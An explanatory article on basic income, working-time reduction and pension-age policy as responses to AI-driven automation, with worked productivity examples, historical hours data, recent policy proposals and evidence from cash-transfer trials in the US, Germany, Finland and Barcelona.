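# Basic income, the pension age and the shorter working week as responses to automation

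## What are the three policies, and what problem are they meant to solve?

Automation is the use of machines, including software, to do work that people used to do. It usually raises *hourly productivity*, which is output divided by hours of human work. A society that produces more per hour can have more goods for the same work, the same goods for less work, or some mixture, and it has to decide who gets the goods and who gets the free time. Basic income, a shorter working week and a lower pension age are ways to distribute both. All three ideas are older than artificial intelligence (AI), and many of their supporters favour them for reasons unrelated to automation. Since 2025, however, company heads and politicians have been recommending them as preparation for a time when AI does much of the work people now do for a living.

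A *basic income* is a regular cash payment to every member of a population, with no means test and no duty to work. The Basic Income Earth Network, an international association that promotes the idea, adds that the payment goes to individuals, so a couple receives two payments. Alaska comes closest to a working example. Since 1982 the state has paid nearly every resident, including children, a yearly dividend from a fund it built from oil revenue. The dividend is typically one or two thousand dollars, far too little to live on, but rich and poor residents get the same amount and nobody has to look for a job to qualify.

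Most schemes called basic income are narrower. *Musk's fantasy for a future where work is optional* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites a Stanford Basic Income Lab count of 163 American pilot programmes, 41 of them still active, and the recipients are usually people on low incomes. These pilots can test how regular cash affects the people who receive it, but not what happens when everybody receives it and everybody's taxes change.

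*Working time reduction* is a cut in standard weekly hours. Whether weekly pay stays the same is a separate decision, which determines who bears the cost. A cut from 40 hours to 32 raises hourly pay by a quarter if weekly pay stays the same, or lowers weekly pay by a fifth if hourly pay stays the same. France cut its standard week from 39 hours to 35 around 2000, and most employees kept their monthly pay. Under the most common model in recent company trials, which the World Economic Forum (2025) calls 100:80:100, employees receive 100% of their pay for 80% of their time in return for 100% of their output. A four-day week of ten-hour days does not reduce working time, because it still totals 40 hours.

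The *pension age* is the age at which a person can claim a full public pension. The *retirement age* is the age at which people actually stop working. The two often differ. One person may stop working at 60 and live on savings, while another draws a pension at 66 and keeps a job. Many public pensions are *pay-as-you-go*, so today's workers' contributions pay for today's pensions. Lowering the pension age therefore tends to both add pensioners and remove contributors. The government can offset this by raising contributions or by cutting the *replacement rate*, the pension as a percentage of the wage it replaces. In 2014, Germany lowered the pension age to 63 for people with 45 years of contributions, while the ordinary pension age kept rising towards 67.

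A basic income gives people money without requiring them to work and lets them choose their hours. A shorter working week reduces the hours people work each week, and a lower pension age means they work fewer years over their lives. A *job guarantee*, a public offer of a paid job to anyone who wants one, often comes up in the same debates. Like a shorter week, it keeps income tied to work, but it also reaches people whom no other employer has hired.

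### How automation changes the demand for work

A job is made up of tasks, and machines take over tasks. *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, gives the standard account of the effects, which an imaginary insurance company can illustrate.

An insurance company employs 100 clerks to settle claims. It buys software that reads the forms and halves the time a clerk needs for each claim. If the number of claims stays the same, 50 clerks can do the work, and the software has displaced the other 50. But settling a claim now costs less, so the company can lower its premiums. If that brings in enough new customers to double the number of claims, it needs all 100 clerks again. Customers who buy no extra insurance have money left over, and when they spend it on restaurants or house repairs, cooks and builders find more work. The software also creates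 new tasks, because somebody has to check the claims it refuses, and design and sell insurance policies that were once too expensive to administer.

In general, hours of human work equal output divided by hourly productivity, so total hours fall only when productivity grows faster than output. If a machine doubles productivity in one office, the effect on national employment depends on what happens to sales, to spending elsewhere and to the supply of new tasks.

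Automation changes how a society divides its income, as well as how many people have jobs. The *labour share* is the part of national income that pays for work, and the *capital share* is the part that goes to the owners of capital (machines, buildings, land and software). Suppose a bakery earns €1,000 a day after paying for flour and power. If €600 goes to the staff and €400 to the owner, the labour share is 60%. If the owner then installs a kneading machine and daily earnings rise to €1,200 while the staff still receive €600, the labour share falls to 50%, even though nobody's wages have been cut. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's framework, displacement pushes the labour share down and new tasks push it up. Higher spending can restore lost jobs without restoring the labour share.

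How far this can go depends on what machines can do. Under *partial automation* they can do some essential tasks without people, and under *full automation* they can do all of them. As long as one essential step still needs a person, cheaper machine work on the other steps tends to make that person more valuable, and displaced workers have other work to move into. Under full automation no such step remains, so the cost of running a machine caps the wage for the same work. If a machine does it for €3 an hour, an employer has no commercial reason to pay a person €20. People might still work because they like it or because some customers prefer a person, but most income would no longer reach people through wages.

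### How people respond to money and time

Each policy also changes people's reasons to work, and economists distinguish two effects. The *income effect* is the change in how much people work that results from being richer or poorer, with the reward for an extra hour unchanged. A nurse who inherits a flat and lets it for €400 a month may give up one night shift, even though her pay rate at the hospital is the same. The *substitution effect* is the change in how much people work that results from a change in the reward for an extra hour. If the hospital raises Sunday pay by half, the same nurse may work a Sunday she would otherwise have taken off.

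A basic income can discourage work in two ways. The payment makes people richer, which inclines them to work less, and the taxes that fund it may reduce what they keep from an extra hour of work. But a basic income may also replace a means-tested benefit, which would strengthen the incentive to work. A claimant who loses 70 cents of benefit for every euro she earns keeps 30 cents, before any tax. She would not lose a basic income by working, so she would keep the whole euro, less tax. Theory can predict the direction of each effect, but the net effect has to be measured.

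The other idea that runs through these debates is the *lump of labour*, the assumption that the amount of work to be done is fixed, so that less work by one person leaves more for another. This is true of two flatmates sharing a sink full of dishes, but much less reliable for a town. A barber who retires leaves his customers to the barber across the street, but he also has less to spend, and the café where he ate lunch may need one fewer waiter. People who expect a shorter week or earlier retirement to open up jobs for others often rely on the assumption without stating it, as do people who count every task a machine takes over as a job permanently lost.

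### AI and employment in late 2026

Large, permanent job loss from AI is a scenario that governments can prepare for. Nobody has yet observed it in a national economy.

The most detailed evidence comes from the United States. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP to track millions of workers up to June 2026. It finds no economy-wide displacement, but employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations highly exposed to AI, meaning those with many tasks that AI can do, is 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of young people in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

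The 19% is the gap between this age group's employment in more and less exposed occupations, not a fall in its total employment. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the three economists' own summary of the results, reports that since November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, the group's employment has fallen by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grown by about 10% in the other three. If employment in each set of occupations started at 100, it went to 89 in the first and 110 in the second, and 89 is 19% less than 110. A graduate who becomes an electrician instead of a programmer adds to employment in the less exposed occupations rather than the more exposed ones, which widens the gap even if the graduate is never out of work.

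Still, the gap is growing. It was 15% in the July 2025 data. It comes mainly from employers hiring fewer young people, with little sign of more dismissals, and it shows up in employment but hardly at all in base pay. The losses are also where one would expect them if AI were the cause. Employment has fallen in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks, and is flat or rising where they use it more to support their own work. The pattern remains after excluding technology firms or accounting for interest rates or remote work.

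Brynjolfsson and colleagues nevertheless decline to call AI the proven cause. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the divergence began before generative AI was in wide use, and the estimates from ADP's data are larger than those from national surveys. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* places their work among several studies that compare occupations' exposure to AI with their employment records. Such comparisons show correlations, and occupations that rely heavily on text and software have had an unusual few years for other reasons too.

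The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR) notes that other researchers have found similar drops in the hiring of exposed young workers in the United States and Britain.

Existing welfare systems are poorly suited to helping people when employers cut hiring rather than lay workers off. Ioana Marinescu, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, told Rogelberg that unemployment insurance depends on a record of earlier employment, which people at the start of their careers may not have. An unconditional payment would reach them. Earlier retirement would apply to older workers, whose employment has held up, and would help the young only if employers then hired them to fill the vacancies.

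### Who has proposed what since 2025

The proposals of the past two years mostly look beyond the present evidence, to a labour market in much worse condition.

In June 2025 Senator Bernie Sanders argued on Joe Rogan's podcast that an employer whose staff become more productive through AI should keep them and cut their week to 32 hours, as Axios' *The four-day workweek gets a new booster* (2025) reports. He had already introduced a bill for a 32-hour week, and his office's *Thirty-Two Hour Workweek Act* specifies no loss of pay.

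OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, also proposed trials of a 32-hour week in a 13-page policy paper in April 2026, but in more cautious terms than the senator. Governments would encourage employers and unions to run time-limited trials "with no loss in pay that hold output and service levels constant", according to the text quoted by NDTV. Employers and unions would then turn the hours saved into a permanently shorter week, paid leave that workers can store up, or both. Under that condition, workers would receive free time only where a firm had shown that it could maintain output and service in fewer hours. OpenAI calls the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory" in its announcement, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026).

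The paper's proposals also include higher taxes on capital, possible taxes on automated labour and a national investment fund, according to Angelo (2026) in *Sam Altman’s big pitch to fix the big AI mess*. According to Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, this Public Wealth Fund would give every citizen a stake in the growth that AI brings, including people who own no shares. This is close to *universal basic capital*, an equal, non-transferable claim for everyone on the income from a stock of capital.

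The fund is consistent with a change in the views of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. He had long favoured basic income and helped to finance a three-year cash experiment with 3,000 low-income participants. Asia Business Daily reports that he told the chief executive of The Atlantic on 30 April 2026 that he believed in the idea less strongly than before. Knight (2026), in *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders*, reports that Altman now prefers public wealth funds or "universal basic compute", which would give people a share of AI computing capacity. Unlike a fixed payment, a claim on capital income rises when the capital share rises. It also falls in a bad year, and a household that lives on it has to absorb the loss.

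In a post of 17 April 2026, which The Washington Times (2026) reproduces in part, Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla, called for a "universal high income" paid by cheques from the federal government. He expects no inflation, because AI and robots would produce goods "far in excess of the increase in the money supply". That could be right if the supply of goods grows at least as fast as the payments, but prices could still rise before then. Musk has given few further details, and it is unclear who would be paid. He calls the income "universal", but the newspaper describes payments to Americans displaced by AI, which would not be a basic income because they would not go to everyone.

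Britain's investment minister, Jason Stockwood, told the Financial Times in January 2026 that the country would have to think about how to "soft-land" industries that disappear. Rogelberg quotes him as suggesting lifelong retraining and "some sort of UBI" (universal basic income), for which he named no amount.

In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, starts with measures to keep people in work: tax incentives for firms that avoid layoffs, training grants, and wage insurance, which compensates people who have to take a lower-paid job. He proposes long-term income support, through a basic income or capital accounts for everyone, if AI "permanently drives down the demand for labor". He calls lasting displacement undesirable and dangerous, and considers it a real possibility because AI replicates human cognition so broadly.

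The company has turned this into a ladder. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a web page with the same title as the essay, outlines American policy for three levels of disruption:

| Unemployment | Main measures |
|---|---|
| About 5% | Training grants, wage insurance, incentives to retain staff, wider access to capital accounts |
| About 10% | Expanded unemployment insurance, help for particular sectors, relief for basic needs |
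| Unprecedented | Replacement income for a large share of the workforce, possibly through basic income, sovereign wealth funds or shared equity |

The first two rows describe partial automation. The last could result from full automation, or from partial automation so fast that new tasks don't emerge quickly enough to replace the automated ones, and the right length of support would differ between the two. Anthropic says it is least sure about this row. It also advises governments to watch wages, labour force participation and the labour share, since people may keep their jobs while their pay and job security decline.

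Technology companies have given earlier retirement much less attention, and its more usual advocates are trade unions. Angelo reports that in March 2026 Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of the bank JPMorgan Chase, listed it with retraining and relocation as things that government incentives might encourage firms to offer. Early retirement offered by firms would not change the public pension age.

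Germany has had the liveliest government debate. Its digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, said in March 2026 that an unconditional basic income could be part of the answer to AI's effects on the labour market. By October he had dropped the term because he thought it too loaded, but he still wanted to examine the concept, according to Unternehmen-Heute's *Wildberger will Grundeinkommens-Konzept weiter prüfen*. He proposed to pay for retraining out of growth and taxes on AI business. On 2 November a journalist asked Chancellor Friedrich Merz whether the country would need a basic income. Walsroder Zeitung's *KI frisst Arbeitsplätze* (2026) describes his reply as sympathetic, but the words it quotes are guarded. Merz said that he had always been reserved about the idea and saw its many drawbacks. He also said that AI would change work so fundamentally that people would have to think about such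 questions in the coming years.

Some advocates support a basic income regardless of the job figures. Mureithi (2026), in *AI, the Future of Work*, welcomes the German discussion but wants a basic income in place before any crisis, as a way of sharing the gains from AI. The official German forecast is mild. Andrea Nahles, who introduced the 2014 pension reform as labour minister and now heads the Federal Employment Agency, expects AI to eliminate 800,000 jobs within 15 years and a similar number to emerge, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Nahles* (2026). Germany has about 46 million people in work, so the loss would be less than 2% of jobs. If she is right, Germany's main task will be moving people from old jobs to new ones.

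## What could the same gain in productivity buy under each policy?

A society can take a rise in hourly productivity as more goods, shorter weeks or shorter careers. One identity sets the limits for all three:

output = number of workers × hours per worker × hourly productivity

Hourly productivity is output divided by hours worked, so when it rises, the same output takes fewer hours. A shorter week reduces the hours per worker, while a shorter career reduces the number of workers. If every generation is the same size and everyone works for 45 years, 45 age groups are at work at any one time. If everyone works for 36 years, 36 are.

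A hypothetical country has 100 workers and 100 residents who do not work. Each worker works 40 hours a week for 45 years and produces €40,000 a year, so the country's yearly output is €4 million. If machines raise hourly productivity by 25% and people go on working as before, output rises to €5 million. The extra €1 million, which is 20% of the new output, is enough to pay every resident a basic income of €5,000 a year.

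The country could instead keep its output at 100 with only 80% of its former hours, because 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. It could do this through a 32-hour week or a 36-year career, which free the same amount of time over a lifetime. With 46 working weeks in a year, eight hours off every week for 45 years and nine fewer years of 40-hour weeks both come to 16,560 hours. With a 32-hour week, everyone earns the old income in less time. With a 36-year career, each worker produces 25% more, but nine more age groups live on pensions. If those pensioners are to live as well as the workers, all the extra output goes to them and take-home pay stays the same.

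The policies can also be combined. A 36-hour week with the old 45-year career gives an output of 112.5, which leaves 12.5 units to share out. A 36-hour week with a 40-year career gives exactly 100, so there is nothing left to share out.

But the gain is only large enough for one of these policies in full. A country that adopts both the 32-hour week and the 36-year career works 64% of its former hours and produces 80 units, a fifth less than before automation. A country that adopts the 32-hour week and also promises everyone a share of the 25 extra units has promised 125 units but produces only 100. It can still pay the basic income, but only by taking the money from existing incomes.

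Senator Sanders's 32-hour week without loss of pay would use up the whole of a 25% gain in productivity. In *How to achieve shorter working hours*, a 2019 report commissioned by the Labour politician John McDonnell, Skidelsky and Kay write that British productivity grew by 3.1% a year between 1950 and 1973, by 2.3% between 1979 and 2007, and by 0.4% in the decade after that. At those rates, a 25% gain takes a little over seven years, ten years and 56 years respectively.

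The example assumes that wages rise in step with productivity and that all kinds of work become more productive at the same time, but either assumption could be wrong.

### If the owners of capital receive the gain

Suppose that 60 of the original 100 units went to wages and 40 to profits.

| | Output | Wages | Profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the gain, 40 hours | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| 40 hours, wages rise with productivity | 125 | 75 | 50 |
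| 40 hours, owners receive the whole gain | 125 | 60 | 65 |
| 32 hours, old weekly pay | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| 32 hours, old hourly pay | 100 | 48 | 52 |

If wages rise with productivity, workers can give up their pay rise in exchange for the shorter week. Their wages return from 75 to 60, and they gain a day off. If the owners receive the whole gain, workers have no pay rise to give up, so keeping weekly pay unchanged for 32 hours reduces profits from 65 to 40. The owners also earned 40 before the machines were introduced, but they have since had to pay for the machines.

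The other two policies face the same difficulty. Payroll contributions are a percentage of wages, and if careers shorten to 36 years while hourly pay stays the same, the wage bill drops to 48 as the number of pensioners rises. To fund a basic income, the state has to tax profits or own some of the capital, because all 25 extra units go to profits.

In *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, Korinek and Juelfs (2022) distinguish progress that raises wages more slowly than output from progress that lowers wages while output grows. In the second case, output might rise to 125 while wages fall from 60 to 50, and the country would need a transfer from profits just to maintain workers' incomes, even if nobody worked fewer hours. Drawing on other economists' research, they report that the labour share has fallen in most countries in recent decades and that less-educated Americans have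 seen their real wages stagnate or decline. Those are losses for particular groups. Their models allow for a fall in the general level of wages, but their historical evidence does not show one.

### If only some work becomes more productive

Now suppose that the 25% gain reaches half of all work, in offices and factories, while hospitals, schools and care homes produce no more per hour than before. The average gain is 12.5%, so total output stays at 100 with a week of about 35.6 hours (40 ÷ 1.125). If everybody works those hours, the output of offices and factories, such as insurance policies and cars, rises from 50 units to 55.6. The output of hospitals, schools and care homes falls from 50 to 44.4, which means 11% less nursing and teaching.

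Keeping both halves at 50 takes 80% of the old hours in offices and factories and all of the old hours in hospitals and schools, or 90% overall. That allows a 36-hour week if about one in nine office and factory workers moves to a hospital or school. A hospital post staffed by a nurse day and night takes 168 hours a week, which requires 4.2 nurses working 40 hours each or nearly 4.7 working 36. A claims clerk would need years of training to fill the gap.

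The country could cut the working week to 32 hours in offices and keep it at 40 in hospitals. Office workers would then get an extra day off for the same weekly pay, and hospitals would have to offer nurses about 25% more per hour to match. Nursing would become more expensive relative to manufactured goods, although nurses were no less productive than before. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol. It matters more as services take up more of the economy. Skidelsky and Kay link the slowdown in Western productivity growth to the shift from manufacturing to services, though they add that output in services is much harder to measure.

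A lower pension age creates the same shortage, because nurses retire along with everyone else. A basic income doesn't directly take hours away from hospitals, but the 12.5 extra units are whatever offices and factories make. People can't spend them on more nursing until there are more nurses.

Korinek and Juelfs reject a uniform cut in working hours. In their model, a planner maximizing total welfare gives free time first to people whose work is least productive and least satisfying, while the most productive keep working longest. Here, that would keep nurses in their jobs and release clerks. The planner can do this only by separating income from hours worked, since otherwise the people with the most free time would be the poorest.

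### Keynes's forecast and the record since

The economist John Maynard Keynes made the best-known forecast of how people would divide such gains. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), he predicted that the standard of living in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times as high a hundred years later. He also described "technological unemployment", which arises when people find ways to save labour faster than they find new uses for it. He expected this to be a temporary phase. He thought that if there were no major wars and little population growth, humanity could come close to solving its "economic problem", the struggle for subsistence, within the century.

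Keynes proposed the fifteen-hour week in his essay as a remedy for idleness and did not derive it from a productivity figure. He believed that people would need some work to be content "for many ages to come", and he wanted to share the remaining work as widely as possible, in three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week.

Put into the identity together, his two forecasts require a large rise in productivity. The average full-time week in Britain was 47 hours in 1929 (Huberman and Minns, 2005, *Hours of Work in Old and New Worlds*). Cutting it to 15 hours on the same income requires hourly productivity to roughly triple. If living standards are also to be four to eight times as high, hourly productivity must rise to between 12.5 and 25 times its starting level, assuming the same share of people work the same number of weeks. That is growth of 2.6% to 3.3% a year for a century. Of the British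 rates above, only the one for 1950 to 1973 falls in that range.

Keynes also expected the gains to be uneven. He thought agriculture, mining and manufacturing might soon need only a quarter of the human effort they then required. If these industries made up half of all work and nothing else changed, a 47-hour week could fall to about 29 hours.

Hours did fall, though by much less than he imagined. The table combines Huberman and Minns's figures for 1870 and 1929 with later ones from JILPT's *Average annual hours actually worked per person in employment* (2026), a table that the Japan Institute for Labour Policy and Training compiles from OECD data. (The OECD is an organisation of mostly rich countries.)

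| Annual hours per worker | 1870 | 1929 | 2000 | 2024 | Change, 1929–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 2,755 | 2,257 | 1,526 | 1,512 | −33% |
| United States | 3,096 | 2,316 | 1,880 | 1,796 | −22% |
| Germany | 3,284 | 2,128 | 1,465 | 1,331 | −37% |
| France | 3,168 | 2,198 | 1,542 | 1,491 | −32% |

Going from 47 hours to 15 would have been a fall of 68%. Even the percentages in the last column overstate how far hours fell, because the early figures cover full-time production workers and the later ones include part-timers. JILPT also warns that the data are suitable for comparing a country's hours over time, but not for ranking countries in a given year.

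The full-time week has shrunk far less than the working year. Skidelsky and Kay report that full-time employees in Britain usually worked 42.5 hours a week in 2018, about 10% less than in 1929. Much of the rest of the decline in annual hours reflects leave and part-time work. Part-time workers made up 26% of the British workforce.

Our World in Data's *Are we working more than ever?* (2020) quotes the economist Dora Costa as saying that the typical American worker worked ten hours a day for six days a week in the 1880s, eight hours for six days in 1920 and eight hours for five days by 1940. After that, Americans took further reductions in working time mostly as holidays, leave and earlier retirement. Some cuts did not last. Huberman and Minns put the American full-time week at 37.3 hours in 1938, when the federal government was urging employers to share out scarce work, and at 42.4 hours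 in 1950.

Shorter careers also took up part of the gain. Across OECD countries, the average age at which men left work fell from 66.3 in 1970 to 62.0 in 2000, and the average for women fell from 64.9 to 59.7, according to the OECD's *Effective age of labour market exit*. Over a 45-year career, the 4.3 years that men gained equal nearly four hours off every 40-hour week. Pension ages fell much less, by nearly two years on average over the whole second half of the century, according to *Trends in Pension Eligibility Ages and Life Expectancy, 1950-2050*. Many people must therefore have stopped work for reasons other than a change in the pension age.

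Since 2000 the age at which people leave work has risen again, reaching 64.7 for men and 63.6 for women by 2024. People live longer than they did in 2000, but they have been spending the extra years at work. According to the OECD's *Expected life years after labour market exit*, a man leaving work in 1970 could expect to live another 11.9 years. That figure rose to 19.0 years in 2011 but was 18.7 in 2024. For women it rose from 15.8 years in 1970 to 23.6 in 2001, then fell to 22.8.

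### Why hours fell less than Keynes expected

Keynes relied on the income effect and left out the substitution effect, which works against it when hourly pay rises. In a chapter on his essay, which Econlib summarises, the economists Gary Becker and Luis Rayo think the behaviour of British gentlemen misled him. A gentleman living on his investments feels only the income effect, while a bricklayer whose hourly pay doubles feels both effects.

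Boppart and Krusell (2016), in *Labor Supply in the Past, Present, and Future*, report that yearly hours worked per head fell by about 0.46% a year across 25 countries between 1870 and 1998. They attribute the fall to an income effect slightly stronger than the substitution effect. In their model, when productivity is multiplied by γ, hours are multiplied by γ^(−ν) and consumption by γ^(1−ν). If ν is zero, the two effects cancel out and productivity growth leaves hours unchanged. The higher ν is, the more of the gain people take as free time.

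Productivity growth of 2.3% a year combined with that fall in hours would put ν at about 0.2. For a gain of 25%, hours then fall to 1.25^(−0.2), or 96% of their old level. If the people in the example could choose their hours, they would work about 38 hours and take 19.5 of the 25 extra units as goods. With hours falling by 0.46% a year, getting from 47 hours to 15 takes about 250 years. Boppart and Krusell conclude that Keynes was right that hours would fall but badly wrong about how much.

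The United States after the Second World War is only an apparent counterexample. Hours per worker kept falling, but hours per head show no downward trend because a larger share of the population went out to work, which roughly offset the fall.

The model treats hours as something people choose. Skidelsky and Kay object that employers have generally set them, and that the big British reductions came when unions were strong, in 1919 and in the decades after the Second World War. They argue that hours stopped falling after 1980 because productivity growth slowed, collective bargaining weakened and pay became more unequal. They cite a calculation by the New Economics Foundation, a British think tank, that the full-time week would have been about 34 hours by 2019 if the trend of 1946 to 1979 had continued. The timing fits their account, but the post-war decades had both strong unions and the fastest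 productivity growth in the British record, so the timing can't show how much each reduced hours.

*Work and Consumption in an Era of Unbalanced Technological Advance* (Friedman, 2015) argues that Keynes has so far been right about output per head but ignored its distribution. The typical American family's income grew much more slowly than average income, so most families never received the gain that was supposed to let them work a shorter week. This is a milder version of the case in which owners receive everything.

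*Getting Out of the Rat Race*, from the Institute for New Economic Thinking, argues that the upper middle class gives up free time to keep pace with what the rich consume. As inequality rose, hours fell more slowly or went up again, and in countries with very high top incomes the better paid now tend to work longer than the low paid. Keynes wrote that the desire for superiority over others "may indeed be insatiable", but he expected other needs to matter more. Huberman and Minns take another, simpler explanation for the longer hours from the economists Linda Bell and Richard Freeman. Where pay is very unequal, a promotion is worth more, and long hours help people to get one.

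These explanations lead to opposite expectations about a law that cuts the standard week to 32 hours. If Boppart and Krusell are right, it would give most workers more free time and fewer goods than they want. If Skidelsky and Kay are right, it would give many full-time workers the shorter hours they already want but lack the power to get. Even then, some of Britain's part-time workers want more hours and cannot find them.

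## How much less do people work when they receive a basic income?

Researchers in the United States and Germany have followed people who received about $1,000 or €1,200 a month for three years with no duty to work. On average, the recipients worked a little over an hour less per week than similar people who received little or nothing. These trials did not test how the taxes needed to fund a basic income would affect work, because the recipients did not pay them.

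### What the payment and the tax each do

Suppose a country's residents earn €4,000 a month on average, counting those who earn nothing. A flat 25% tax on all earnings raises €1,000 a month per resident, which the government pays out as a basic income.

| Monthly earnings | Tax | Basic income | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| €0 | €0 | €1,000 | +€1,000 |
| €2,000 | €500 | €1,000 | +€500 |
| €4,000 | €1,000 | €1,000 | €0 |
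| €8,000 | €2,000 | €1,000 | −€1,000 |

If there are no other taxes, everyone keeps €75 of each extra €100 they earn, so the substitution effect discourages work at every level of earnings. The income effect differs from person to person. The resident on €2,000 is €500 richer and may work less for that reason too. The resident on €8,000 is €1,000 poorer and so has a reason to work more, while the one on €4,000 faces only the substitution effect. Gains and losses across the country add up to zero, so the income effects partly cancel out, but the substitution effects do not because they all discourage work.

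A means-tested benefit discourages work mainly among people with low earnings. If the government guarantees €1,000 and withdraws 50 cents for every euro earned, the benefit falls to zero when earnings reach €2,000. People who earn less than that keep €50 of each extra €100 instead of €75. Those who earn more receive no benefit, so the scheme costs less and the tax rate can be lower. If the government withdraws the benefit euro for euro, someone who earns €900 is no better off than someone who earns nothing.

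With a withdrawal rate of 25%, the benefit falls to zero at earnings of €4,000. If earnings above €4,000 are then taxed at 25%, everyone ends up with the same amount of money as under the basic income and flat tax. Economists call this version a *negative income tax*. The incentive to work is the same whether the state pays everyone and taxes most of them, or pays only the difference.

### What the trials found

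Four randomised trials provide much of the recent evidence from rich countries. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) studies payments to young adults on low incomes in Texas and Illinois, in an experiment that Sam Altman helped to finance. *Basic income and labor supply* (Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues, 2025) evaluates Germany's Pilotprojekt Grundeinkommen, which was funded by private donations. *Removing Welfare Traps* (Verho, Kanninen and Hämäläinen, 2021) examines a Finnish experiment with unemployed people. *The employment effects of a means-tested guaranteed income policy* (Verlaat, Todeschini and Ramos, 2025) examines a city programme for poor families in Barcelona.

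| Trial | Recipients and payment | Comparison group | Effect on employment | Effect on hours and other income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas and Illinois, 2020–2023 | 1,000 people, $1,000 a month for three years | 2,000 people on $50 a month | −3.9 points | −1.4 hours a week, −$1,800 a year |
| Germany, 2021–2024 | 107 people, €1,200 a month for three years | 1,580 people, no payment | −0.3 points | −1.3 hours a week, −€650 a year after tax |
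| Finland, 2017–2018 | 2,000 people, €560 a month for two years | People on the ordinary unemployment benefit | +1.5 days in the first year | – |
| Barcelona, 2017–2019 | 822 households, €422 a month on average for 23 months | 378 households, no payment | −10.2 points | – |

The German and Finnish effects are small enough to be due to chance. Only the American and German payments resemble a basic income, because the Finnish payment went only to unemployed people and the Barcelona payment shrank as a household's income rose.

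### Extra cash with nothing withdrawn

In Texas and Illinois the payment added about 40% to household incomes that averaged $29,900. For each dollar paid, recipients' own income, not counting the payment, fell by about 16 cents. Household income fell by about 29 cents on the same basis, because partners and other adults at home also worked less. Most of the reduction in work came from people being out of work, and those who had jobs cut their hours only a little. The effect grew over the three years, although it may have begun to shrink near the end, when recipients were looking harder for work.

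Vivalt and colleagues found that recipients of cash payments worked less and used the time mainly for leisure. Some supporters of such payments hope that people will use the security to hold out for a better job, retrain or care for relatives. But recipients' jobs were no better than those of the comparison group, and the researchers could rule out an average wage gain of more than 60 cents an hour. Recipients also spent no more time on childcare. Younger recipients may have studied more, but this can't explain most of the fall in work.

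Hours fell by almost the same amount in the German study, although Bernhard and colleagues report no effect on employment. With only 107 recipients, their estimate has a margin of error of about five percentage points either way, so they could have missed a fall as large as the American one. The Germans also seem to have cut their hours differently. The share in full-time work fell by 5.1 points relative to the comparison group, while the share in part-time work rose by 3 points. Low-paid American jobs often don't offer a choice between full-time and part-time work. Among the American participants who had a job at the start, 44% wanted to work either more or fewer hours than they did.

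The two groups also differed. The Germans lived alone, had net incomes of €1,100 to €2,600 a month, and had not been unemployed for more than a year. The Americans were poorer, only 58% of them had a job at the start, and more than half had children at home.

The German data also show why a trial needs a comparison group. Recipients' working week grew by 1.4 hours during the trial, while the comparison group's grew by 2.8 hours. Young adults tend to move into longer hours and better pay anyway, and the payment slowed that down. A survey of recipients alone would have suggested that the money made them work more.

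Economic Security Project's *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026), a memo by a group that campaigns for cash payments, concludes from more than 40 small American pilots that cash strengthens employment. The memo combines randomised trials with weaker designs and participants' own accounts. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (2026), by Kevin Corinth and Hannah Mayhew of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, counts at least 122 pilots between 2017 and 2025. In the 30 randomised trials with published employment results, the payments raised the share of people with a job by an average of 0.8 percentage points.

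Only four of those 30 trials paid 500 people or more, and a small trial can easily miss an effect of a few percentage points or show one by chance. Many pilots also pay less, or for a shorter time. In Chelsea, Massachusetts, about 1,070 recipients got $400 a month for nine months, with no significant effect on employment or hours. In the Baby's First Years trial, mothers who received $333 a month worked as much as those who received $20. In Compton, California, payments averaging $450 a month for two years moderately reduced recipients' other income. These results suggest that small or brief payments have very little effect on how much people work, and that larger and longer ones reduce it somewhat.

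Alaska provides the best evidence on a permanent payment. Bernhard and colleagues cite a study by the economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu, who found that the state's dividend had no effect on employment and raised part-time work by 1.8 percentage points. Because everyone in Alaska receives the dividend, their estimate includes any jobs created when residents spend it. A trial with scattered recipients would not capture those jobs.

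But Alaska's 2019 dividend of $1,606 was only about $134 a month. If employment fell in proportion to the payment, the 3.9-point fall in the American trial would be half a point in Alaska, which would be hard to detect in state employment figures. Residents also don't pay for the dividend through a tax on their work.

Reviewers have also found no systematic evidence that cash transfers discourage work in low- and middle-income countries. Vivalt and colleagues mention an exception from South Africa, where working-age adults worked much less once someone in their three-generation household started receiving a pension.

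### When earning more reduces the benefit

Finland's experiment instead tested the effect of letting people keep a basic income when they found work. The €560 payment replaced a minimum unemployment benefit of the same size, so people without work were no richer than before. Keeping the payment after finding a full-time job lowered their *participation tax rate* by 23 percentage points. This rate is the share of a new job's pay that a person loses through taxes and reduced benefits.

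Despite that large improvement in incentives, recipients worked only about a day and a half more in the first year than the comparison group, whose members averaged 49 days. The reform also ended the duty to take part in job-search and training programmes. Ending that duty could have reduced employment and hidden some of the gain from better incentives, but recipients still spent almost 100 days of 2017 in such programmes.

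In Barcelona, where the benefit was means-tested, the effect was far larger. After nearly two years, 47% of those in the comparison group who would have received the benefit were working, and the programme lowered that share by 10.2 points, or 22%. The designers also randomly assigned families different withdrawal rates. Some lost a euro of benefit for every euro they earned, while others lost 25 cents per euro on the first €250 of monthly earnings and 35 cents per euro on the rest.

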